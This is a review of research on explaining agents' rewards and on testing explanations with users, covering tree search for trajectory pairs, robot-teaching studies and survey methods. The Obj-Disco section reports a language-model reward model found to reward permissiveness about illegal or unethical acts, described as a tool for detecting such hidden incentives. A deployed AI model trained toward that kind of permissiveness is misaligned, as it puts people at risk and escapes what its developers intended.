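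The main search algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. It tries every state on the recorded path as a starting point. From each one, it builds a tree of alternative action sequences in four repeated steps:

1. It selects a promising sequence that it has not fully explored.
2. It extends the sequence by one action.
3. It continues with random actions until the fragment ends, and scores the resulting pair.
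4. It uses the score to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

After ten rounds, the algorithm commits to the best action and starts again from the next state. It ignores actions that the policy would almost never take. Once it has an alternative for every starting point, it returns the pair with the highest score. A faster algorithm departs from the recorded path for three actions and then lets the policy continue.

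The shaping problem can affect this method because its users see fragments. If the two warehouse fragments took five steps each, they would average 1.0 and 0.8 per step under the original reward, and 1.0 and 1.4 under the shaped one. The search favours pairs with a large difference in reward, so it may select pairs whose difference comes from the potential. The problem is worse for short fragments because the same potential is spread over fewer steps. The fragments that the tree search chose averaged 2.8 steps.

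### Testing the pairs on a neural network

Wehner and colleagues measured how much a neural network, standing in for a person, could learn from the pairs. Their environment was a simulated building with seven people to rescue and a fire to put out. They trained an expert agent on a known reward, learned a second reward from 1,000 of its runs, and generated 1,000 pairs to explain the learned reward.

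The researchers trained the stand-in network on 800 of the pairs. It received 46 hand-written features of each fragment, such as the average distance from an object, and learned to predict both fragments' rewards and the difference between them. The researchers compared its predictions with the learned reward on 600 new pairs. Training on pairs from the tree search produced the best predictions. Predictions were significantly worse with pairs from the faster algorithm and much worse with random pairs. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the faster algorithm.

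Even the best correlation was no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples or that the 46 features omitted relevant information. They also found that the learned reward was noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike. An accurate explanation of such a reward will confuse people, which is useful here because it alerts them to the inconsistency.

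They measured correlation because it ignores changes that don't matter, such as doubling every reward or adding a constant. But correlation is affected by potential-based shaping, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. A learner who had understood an equivalent reward with a different potential would get a lower score, even though they could predict the agent's best policy perfectly.

The weights in the table suit a network that can process 46 features at once and learn from 800 examples. Wehner and colleagues expect people to need different weights. They tested one learned reward in one environment with no human participants, so the result shows that the pairs contain information about the reward, but not that users can extract that information.

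### Measuring whether people understand a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides reward explanations into two categories. Feature-space explanations describe the reward itself. They can list all features and weights or only the most important ones, or combine several features into a broader concept. Policy-space explanations show what the reward leads to. They include the best and worst paths, a selection of important decisions, and reward bars, which other researchers developed for rewards with named parts.

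Sanneman and Shah also propose four measures of how well someone has understood a reward:

- In free response, people describe how the robot decides, and researchers extract the features they mention and how they rank them.
- In feature selection, people pick the relevant features from a list and give them relative weights.
- In preference elicitation, people choose the path that the robot would rate highest, and the score is the share of correct choices.
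- In best demonstration, people show the path that they think earns the most reward.

The score for the first two is the number of features and rankings that the person's and the robot's lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. Robot B penalizes crashing (10), crossing the carpet (8) and each step (1), so its list has three features and three rankings. An owner who names only crashing and steps, in the right order, matches two features and one ranking and scores 3/6, or 0.5.

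The same owner would score perfectly on the other two measures if asked about the two routes, because someone who thinks Robot B is avoiding a crash also expects it to take the long corridor. The measures based on behaviour can't detect this misunderstanding, so a study also needs questions about features.

The score for a demonstration is

1 − (R(best) − R(shown)) / R(best).

If the owner demonstrated the short corridor, which is worth −1 to Robot B, the score would be 1 − 5/4 = −0.25. If the designer then added 100 points to every trip, the robot would choose the same route, but the owner's score would rise to 1 − 5/104 = 0.95. Sanneman and Shah add the four measures together as if they shared a scale from 0 to 1, which is safe only if the researchers set the reward's zero point sensibly. Dividing the shortfall by the difference in reward between the best and worst available paths would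 avoid the problem.

They expected feature-space explanations to work better in simple settings and policy-space explanations to work better in complex ones. Their later experiment with participants, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), varied the number of features in the reward. When the reward had more features, participants understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, and explaining it through broader concepts came second. Both are feature-space explanations, so the results don't support the prediction for complex rewards, at least when complexity means more features.

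Full or nearly full descriptions of the reward went with a higher workload, while broader concepts went with a lower workload and better ratings when the reward was complex. A developer could therefore show the concepts first and let users open the full description. If the reward is a neural network, neither the concepts nor the full description is available until someone finds features that describe the network well.

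### Naming the feature that needs more teaching

An owner who understands that a reward is wrong still has to correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it needs help with, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to a laptop.

The robot finds this feature by checking how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup is upright in all ten but the distance to the laptop varies widely, the teacher was probably attending to the cup's angle and not to the distance. What counts as wide differs between angles and distances, so the researchers first simulate teachers who attend to each feature and teachers who ignore it. The robot then calculates which set of neglected features best explains the variation it observed. A language model removes features that hardly anyone would care about, such as the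 distance to a fork.

After the person gives new demonstrations, the algorithm uses them mainly as evidence about the named feature, and the old ones mainly as evidence about the other features. For each set, it assigns a high β to the features that the person presumably attended to and a low β to the others.

Merker and colleagues tested the explanations with 12 people who taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person used three versions of the system, in different orders, and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks per version. In one version the robot only asked for more demonstrations, in another it first showed what it would currently do, and in the third it named the neglected feature. The reward column shows how much the new demonstrations improved the paths that the learned reward would select, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the true reward.

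| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was significantly better for the reward than either alternative (p < 0.001), but only by about 2% of the range. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

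Most of the measured advantage came from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers treated the old and new demonstrations equally, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other two versions. When they applied the special weighting to all three versions, the remaining differences were not significant. However, the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to, because otherwise it would rest on a guess about what they had in mind.

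The explanation changed how people gave demonstrations. Most said they had emphasised the feature it named, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. After watching the robot's current behaviour, people often picked the wrong feature to correct. Those who preferred watching the robot liked having a concrete path to fix.

The robot asks to find out whether a feature was neglected or unimportant, but the study did not test whether this works, because the researchers told all participants that all four features mattered. They also made sure that the robot always named the right feature. A robot that named the wrong one would direct people's attention away from the real gap and then misread their demonstrations.

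### Questions that inform both sides

A robot that learns from comparisons has to choose which paths to show, and users draw conclusions from its choice. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that never comes down to stack them. The robot learns the right height from the answer, but the user concludes that it still doesn't know where the dishes go.

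Two paths that both stack the dishes, at slightly different heights, would give the user the right impression but teach the robot little. Habibian and colleagues therefore look for questions that inform both the user and the robot. In the example, one path stays low throughout, and the other rises at first and then comes down to stack the dishes. To find such questions, the robot uses a model that predicts what each one will lead the user to infer about the robot's learned behaviour and its certainty about each feature.

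In simulations and user studies, robots that chose questions both to learn from the answers and to show users what they had learned so far learned as quickly as robots that asked only the most informative questions. Users could also follow what these robots had learned. When robots chose questions only for their own benefit, users found out no more about the robots' learning than they did from random questions.

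In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) combine comparisons with the spoken explanation from their May study. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features. It discards its estimates for the neglected ones, treating all values as equally likely, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one about a neglected feature. In the explanation, the robot asks the user to focus on that feature when comparing the two paths.

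In the study, each of 12 participants used the robot with the better starting estimates, with the explanations, with both, and with neither. They answered ten questions per task about simulated paths. The better estimates and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002).

| Effect of the explanations on users | Result |
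|---|---|
| Ease of answering | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding the purpose of the questions | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Workload | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| Feeling able to express what the robot needs to learn | No significant difference (p = 0.113) |
| Ranking of the four versions | No significant difference (p = 0.231) |

As in the May study, the explanations changed two things at once. Users heard which feature to consider, and the algorithm interpreted their answers as if they had considered nothing else. None of the four conditions separates these effects. The researchers again supplied the correct list of neglected features, and they defined the true reward themselves, so "better" means closer to the goals participants were given. An owner with personal preferences has no predefined reward to compare the learned one against.

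Focusing on one feature can also keep the robot from learning how to weigh that feature against others. If answers concern only the distance to a person, the robot learns to keep away but not how much coffee it may risk spilling to do so. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. One participant also commented that they were unsure how much priority the named feature should have over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested this with people.

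Choosing between paths was physically much easier than guiding the arm. On the same questionnaire, participants rated its physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who gave demonstrations after an explanation in May. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

### Describing a language model's reward in words

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses and is usually trained on human comparisons of them. Nobody has a complete list of what it rewards. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a method intended to produce such a list.

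The method uses copies of the language model saved at different points during training. It builds up an approximation of the reward,

reward ≈ w₁ × (score on objective 1) + w₂ × (score on objective 2) + …,

where each objective is a short description such as "increase response length and verbosity". In each round, the method finds prompts for which the current list predicts the reward badly. A language model reads the responses to these prompts from successive copies and proposes objectives that might account for the change. The method picks the proposal that reduces the error most.

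The proposal must then pass two checks. First, several other language models score responses using only the description, and their scores must agree with the objective's own scores. Second, the average score must follow a simple trend over training, such as steady growth or growth that levels off. The second check could exclude a real incentive whose effect rises early in training and later falls.

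In one case study, the reward model was supposed to promote helpfulness. The objectives Obj-Disco listed in one run included more specific advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). A developer most needs to know about the last of these, even though it has the smallest weight. Over 34 runs, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective 59% of the time, as judged by another language model, so a developer who ran it only once would have had a 41% chance of missing the problem. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance found one 44% of the time, and asking a language model for objectives never did.

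Chen and colleagues also trained new models on the discovered objectives. These models earned more than 90% of the reward that the original training achieved. The figure is hard to interpret because the calculation doesn't subtract what the model earned before training. If a model earned 8 points before training and the original training raised this to 10, a new model with 9 points would score 90% with only half the improvement.

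The two tests with people gave more modest results. In the first, participants saw responses from successive stages of training and chose which of four objectives the responses illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples that Obj-Disco had selected and 25.5% of the time with random examples, where guessing would give 25%. If the reported margins of error are 95% intervals, each figure is based on about 220 answers. The selected examples clearly helped, but most answers were still wrong.

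In the second test, participants saw a response from the originally trained model and picked the most similar of four responses from other models. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, the model trained on objectives obtained by simply asking a language model 27.1%, the untrained model 20.6%, and the model trained on objectives from a filtering method 16.7%. Obj-Disco's lead over each alternative was significant. Training on its objectives therefore produced responses more like the original's. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that those objectives caused the original behaviour, but two different rewards can produce similar behaviour, as they do for Robots A and B.

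## How explanations are tested with users

Participants in the studies described so far predicted actions, diagnosed failures, steered robots and filled in questionnaires. Each task measures something different, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What researchers do | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Compare the explanation with the agent, usually by computer | The explanation matches the agent, though users may still misread it |
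| Predicting the next action | Ask what the agent will do | Users can anticipate the agent in situations like those tested |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Break something and ask what is wrong | Users can locate a fault |
| Ranking behaviours by reward | Ask which path the agent would rate highest | Users know what the agent prefers, but perhaps not why |
| Joint performance | Score the user and the agent together | The team does better, for whatever reason |
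| Satisfaction | Give users a questionnaire | Users like the explanation |
| Trust | Give users a questionnaire, or count how often they rely on the agent | Users are willing to rely on the agent, whether or not they should |
| Workload | Give users a questionnaire | Users don't find the task too demanding |

Many researchers don't test their explanations with users. Milani and colleagues surveyed 49 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) in 2022 and found user studies in 12 of them (24%). In their larger 2024 survey, 16 of 74 papers (22%) had user studies, according to Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share for explainable AI as a whole at 0.7%. That is probably too low, because it is based on a search of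 titles and abstracts for terms such as "user experiment", which would miss any paper that mentions its user study only in the main text.

### Fidelity without participants

Developers can measure fidelity automatically. If the explanation is a simpler copy of the policy, such as a decision tree, they usually calculate the share of states in which the copy picks the same action as the agent. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for comparing explanation methods, measures fidelity and stability without recruiting participants. One of its arguments for this approach is that people may rate an explanation highly because it is persuasive.

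A high share of matching actions can still be weak evidence that a copy behaves like the agent. In *ReShap* (2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao copied the policies of neural networks into decision trees and simple equations. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, so any copy would match it perfectly. In a simulated moon landing, a few different actions just before touchdown can matter more than many higher up. A decision tree agreed with one agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's reward, while a logistic regression model agreed in 73% and earned 198%.

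Correctly predicting an agent's actions also doesn't prove that a user understands its reasons. A user could predict Robot A's route every time with the rule "avoid the corridor with the carpet" without knowing why the robot avoids it.

### Measuring what users can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. They call such measures objective. (*XRL-Bench* uses the same word for measures that involve no people at all.)

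In one example, a soldier protects a villager from skeletons in a small game world. Participants could predict the soldier's next step, its sub-goal (crossing the nearest bridge) or its overall goal (protecting the villager rather than killing as many skeletons as possible). They could also look for a change that would make the soldier act differently, such as moving the villager three tiles closer.

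Each task used to test explanations has drawbacks. Predictions of the agent's next action are easy to check, but the action may be easy to guess, and an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal. To test whether people can identify the overall goal, researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. Sub-goals are a useful level between the two, but researchers have no agreed definition of them and may have to label them by hand. When people and agents work as a team, researchers can count completed tasks or the times the partners get in each other's way, but a team may improve without the people understanding the agent.

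Researchers also have to avoid giving away the answer to a test question in the explanation. If an explanation states which change would alter the agent's action, a question about that change tests only whether participants have read the explanation. In the Pac-Man study by Septon and colleagues, many participants who saw reward bars had a similar advantage.

The comprehension task in *ReShap* has a related problem. Fifty participants received Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree, and worked out the tree's action in four cases. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 (0.00) is below 1.97 and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08, so the reader then goes left twice and arrives at action 7. The features come from a neural network and have no names, so participants could get every answer right without knowing whether the agent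 was responding to a ghost or a pill. The task also marked answers against the tree's action, which isn't always the original agent's.

Qian and colleagues list the features' missing meanings as a limitation and hope to use features that people can recognise instead. The current task shows whether people can follow a tree, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether they understand the agent.

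### Questionnaires for satisfaction, trust and workload

Robert Hoffman and colleagues published a widely used set of questionnaires for explainable AI in 2018. Participants rate how far they agree with each statement on a five-point scale. The satisfaction scale covers whether the explanation helped them understand the system, was detailed and complete enough, and lets them judge when to trust the system. The trust scale covers whether they find the system predictable, reliable and safe. It also includes a statement that they are wary of the system, and agreeing with it lowers their trust score.

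Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often use these scales without knowing enough about survey design, which can bias the results. Answers may also depend on how a question is worded and who the participants are. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend using the scales alongside objective questions, since people are unlikely to adopt an explanation they dislike.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. If someone who has studied an explanation gives ratings of 70, 10, 40, 60, 30 and 30, in that order, the simple average is 40.

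In the original version, participants also go through all 15 pairs of these six items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. If our participant chose mental demand five times, effort four times, time pressure three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted score is

(5 × 70 + 4 × 60 + 3 × 40 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 30) / 15 = 53.

Studies that use different versions can therefore report different scores for the same experience. A low score may also mean that the participant ignored the explanation and so had less work to do.

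### Believing that one understands

Milani and colleagues warn that it isn't enough to test whether people believe an explanation is useful. Towers and colleagues have since shown how far this belief can differ from how well people perform with the explanation. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people recruited online tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, and answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

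| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but with the descriptions they did little better than chance. When they were "very confident" about a description, they were right in only 21% of cases. People liked the reward summaries least but did slightly better with them than with the descriptions, so a researcher who measured only satisfaction would have recommended the descriptions over the summaries.

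The reward summaries are based on temporal reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value by time step. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life about half the time, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, they were right about 30% of the time. So most people could use the sign of the expected rewards but not their size or timing.

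The saliency maps misled participants. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the network relied on different parts of the screen for a given goal than the participants expected.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half the tasks are hard. Without an explanation, users hand over 50% of each kind to the agent. With a reassuring explanation, which stresses how much the agent has learned, they hand over 80% of each. With a specific explanation, which describes what makes a task hard for the agent, they hand over 85% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones. The last column is calculated assuming that users succeed on 60% of the tasks they do themselves, easy or hard.

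| | Easy tasks handed over | Hard tasks handed over | Average | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Reassuring explanation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Specific explanation | 85% | 35% | 60% | 67.5% |

The reassuring explanation raises average trust by 30 percentage points, three times as much as the specific one. But users complete no more tasks than without an explanation, because their gains on easy tasks are offset by equal losses on hard ones. Only the specific explanation calibrates their trust. It reduces the average gap between reliance and the agent's success rate from 30 percentage points to 5, while the reassuring one leaves the gap at 30.

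However, matching reliance to the success rate isn't quite ideal. Users who handed over every easy task and no hard ones would complete 75% of the tasks. The right amount of reliance also depends on how well users can do the tasks themselves. If they could do only 20% of them, they should hand over everything, because the agent would do better even on hard tasks.

To measure calibration, researchers must know how well the agent does different kinds of tasks and record how much people rely on it for each kind. Conlon and colleagues came close by comparing how much of the driving people left to the robot under good and bad reports. *ReShap* describes a "trust calibration" task in which participants watch clips of the original agent and the decision tree and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. The ratings can show whether people trust the two equally, but researchers would have to compare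 them with how reliable each one is to find out whether that trust is deserved.

### What the comparison group sees

Participants who do well after seeing an explanation might have done just as well without it, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group with no explanation. They add that this group could receive a plain description of the agent's next action, because people often accept a description as an explanation. The Ms. Pac-Man study included such descriptions as one of its four kinds of explanation, so they can serve as a baseline. The reward summaries beat them by only six percentage points.

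A group given no explanation also has less to read and less reason to think about the agent. Researchers can test for this by giving that group an equal amount of true but irrelevant information. For Robot A, they could describe its battery and wheels in as many words as the real explanation takes. If these participants come to trust the robot as much as those who read the real explanation, the explanation's content didn't cause the increase in trust.

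Giving users a false explanation is a harsher test. Researchers could tell half the owners of Robot A that it avoids the corridor because of the carpet, which is the true explanation for Robot B and fits everything Robot A does. If these owners are just as satisfied as the others, satisfaction measures how plausible an explanation sounds, not whether it is right. The researchers would have to tell these owners the true explanation afterwards. Random explanations, such as the random reports Conlon and colleagues used, serve much the same purpose.

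A study can also give everyone the same explanation and vary only the help they get with it. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), all participants used the same dashboard to see how a prediction model worked. Some could ask an assistant built on a language model about it, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Any difference in their predictions must come from the form of the help.

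When the control group gets other information in place of an explanation, that information can also affect the result. In their behaviour-prediction tasks, Zhang and colleagues let the control group look back through earlier states of the game and gave the other group causal graphs instead. This is fairer than giving the control group nothing, but if the graph group does worse, the reason might be that the graphs are poor or that the history helped the control group.

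### Who sees what, and how many people

In a within-subject study, every participant sees every kind of explanation, so researchers can compare the same person's answers across explanations. Towers and colleagues used this design and got 400 answers for each explanation from 100 people. The drawback is that people carry over what they learn from one explanation to the next. Someone who has just watched videos of the agents may interpret the next saliency map differently. Towers and colleagues randomized the order, which spreads this effect across the explanations but doesn't remove it.

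*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a before-and-after test for language models. Participants guess how a model will answer a question, then guess again after reading its explanation. The instructions stress that they should guess the model's answer, not the correct one, because otherwise the study would measure their knowledge of the world. The second guess may improve just because people have thought for longer, so such a study also needs participants who guess twice without an explanation, as in the Crafter experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues.

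In a between-subject study, each participant sees only one kind of explanation. This prevents one explanation from affecting how a participant responds to another, but researchers need many more people than if each participant saw every kind. They would need about 350 people per group, each answering one question, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct at the usual 5% significance level. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than might be expected, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

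The number of questions also affects how far a study's results generalize. All 50 participants in *ReShap* answered the same four questions, so adding participants would still have shown only how people handle those four cases. Towers and colleagues spread their participants over 80 combinations of game state and goal.

Scores also need to be compared with the guessing rate. If participants either know the answer or guess, the share who know it is (a − g) / (1 − g), where a is the share of correct answers and g is the guessing rate. This gives 37% for the Ms. Pac-Man videos and 13% for the reward summaries. However, people don't guess each answer equally often. With the next-action descriptions, participants chose "survive" in 36% of cases, so they would have been right about 36% of the agents whose goal was to survive even if they had understood nothing. Towers and colleagues used each goal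 equally often, which keeps the overall guessing rate at 25%.

### When two explanations are no better than one

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger studies in the field, with 270 participants. They saw explanations of an agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forces it to take harmful actions. The local explanation gives two numbers for a state and action: the expected reward for the task and the expected cost of safety violations. The global explanation is a graph that groups similar states and shows how the agent moves between the groups. The combined explanation, xSRL, adds the two numbers to the graph and marks whether each action serves the task or safety.

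Each participant saw one kind of explanation and one of three methods for making the agent safe, so there were nine groups of 30. Participants answered the same three questions about an unprotected agent and a protected one: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would succeed. For a fourth question, they chose which agent was safer. The last column of the table averages the results for the three safety methods.

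| Explanation | Unsafe agents | Safe agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% | 68.88% | 70% |
| Global | 60.37% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Combined | 60.37% | 77.4% | 81% |

Shefin and colleagues predicted that the combined explanation would be better than either part alone, and they consider this confirmed. But for unsafe agents, where users most need help, it did exactly as well as the graph alone, so adding the numbers brought no measurable benefit. For safe agents, its lead of 3.7 percentage points is 10 of 270 answers, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The graph does seem to have helped, since both explanations that included it did better than the local one.

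(One figure in the paper's detailed results must be a misprint. It gives 40.2% for the graph alone with one of the safety methods, but the average of 73.7% requires about 67.8%.)

The study had no group without an explanation. All participants had watched videos of the agent failing under attack and succeeding with protection, so some might have picked the safer agent from the videos alone. Participants who guessed would have been right half the time. The local explanations showed the states with the highest estimated risk, which suits a study of safety but doesn't show how well people understand the agent on an ordinary run.

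The study also shows why fidelity and comprehension need separate tests. The graph correctly predicted the unprotected agent's actions under attack 43% of the time, but the three protected agents' actions only 32% to 34% of the time. Yet participants answered more questions correctly about the protected agents. They may have learned that these agents usually stay safe, which is enough to answer some of the questions, without learning much about how the agents move.

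### Training time and expertise

A poor result can mean that an explanation is bad or that participants never learned to read it. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study saw four unfamiliar kinds of explanation in a survey that took a median of 14 minutes, and some said they were confused. Towers and colleagues would put more effort into the instructions if they repeated the study. They would also add attention checks, although participants who took longer were only slightly more accurate overall.

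*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of planning software, allowed more time. Its 131 participants watched a 90-second video, tried a toy example for 10 minutes, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for a good plan. The researchers kept only people who had used the explanations at least once and had found at least one workable set of goals. This excluded people who gave up on the explanations, so the results may overstate how well the tool would work for users who are free to ignore it.

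Participants should also resemble the people who will use the explanation. The Ms. Pac-Man task imitates debugging, which is normally a developer's job, but the participants were members of the public. Developers might have benefited more from the reward summaries, which require some idea of how agents learn from rewards. But experts may also do well because of what they already know. In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, experienced players of strategy games chose among eight plans for countering an enemy that is building heavy units. Someone who has played many such games can rule out several plans without looking at a graph.

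### Replacing people with a trained stand-in

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers test explanations on programs instead of people. Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a reward from pairs of trajectories, and Finkelstein and colleagues used simulated observers that had information about only part of the environment. A program can process thousands of explanations overnight, so researchers can practically compare many versions of a method.

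People may be unable to predict an agent from explanations even if a program standing in for them learns to do so. The Ms. Pac-Man reward summaries are a likely example. The agent rewarded for surviving receives 0.5 at every step, while the one rewarded for eating dots receives 1 for each dot. People mostly couldn't tell the summaries apart, although a program that knew the reward functions could probably have distinguished many of them.

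A stand-in's failure isn't conclusive either, because people have knowledge that it lacks. An owner who reads "carpet" thinks of dirt and wet wheels, but a network trained only on routes would need many examples to learn what the word refers to.

A stand-in can reasonably replace people in choosing between explanations if researchers have already shown that it ranks explanations as people do, on the same kind of task and for the same kind of user. Agreement on the better of two explanations is weak evidence of this, since it would happen half the time by chance. Agreement on the order of four would happen by chance only once in 24 times. Even then, researchers should test the chosen explanation on people, because a method tuned to suit the stand-in may exploit abilities that people lack. Researchers also have to measure satisfaction, trust and workload in people, because these are facts about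 the people themselves.
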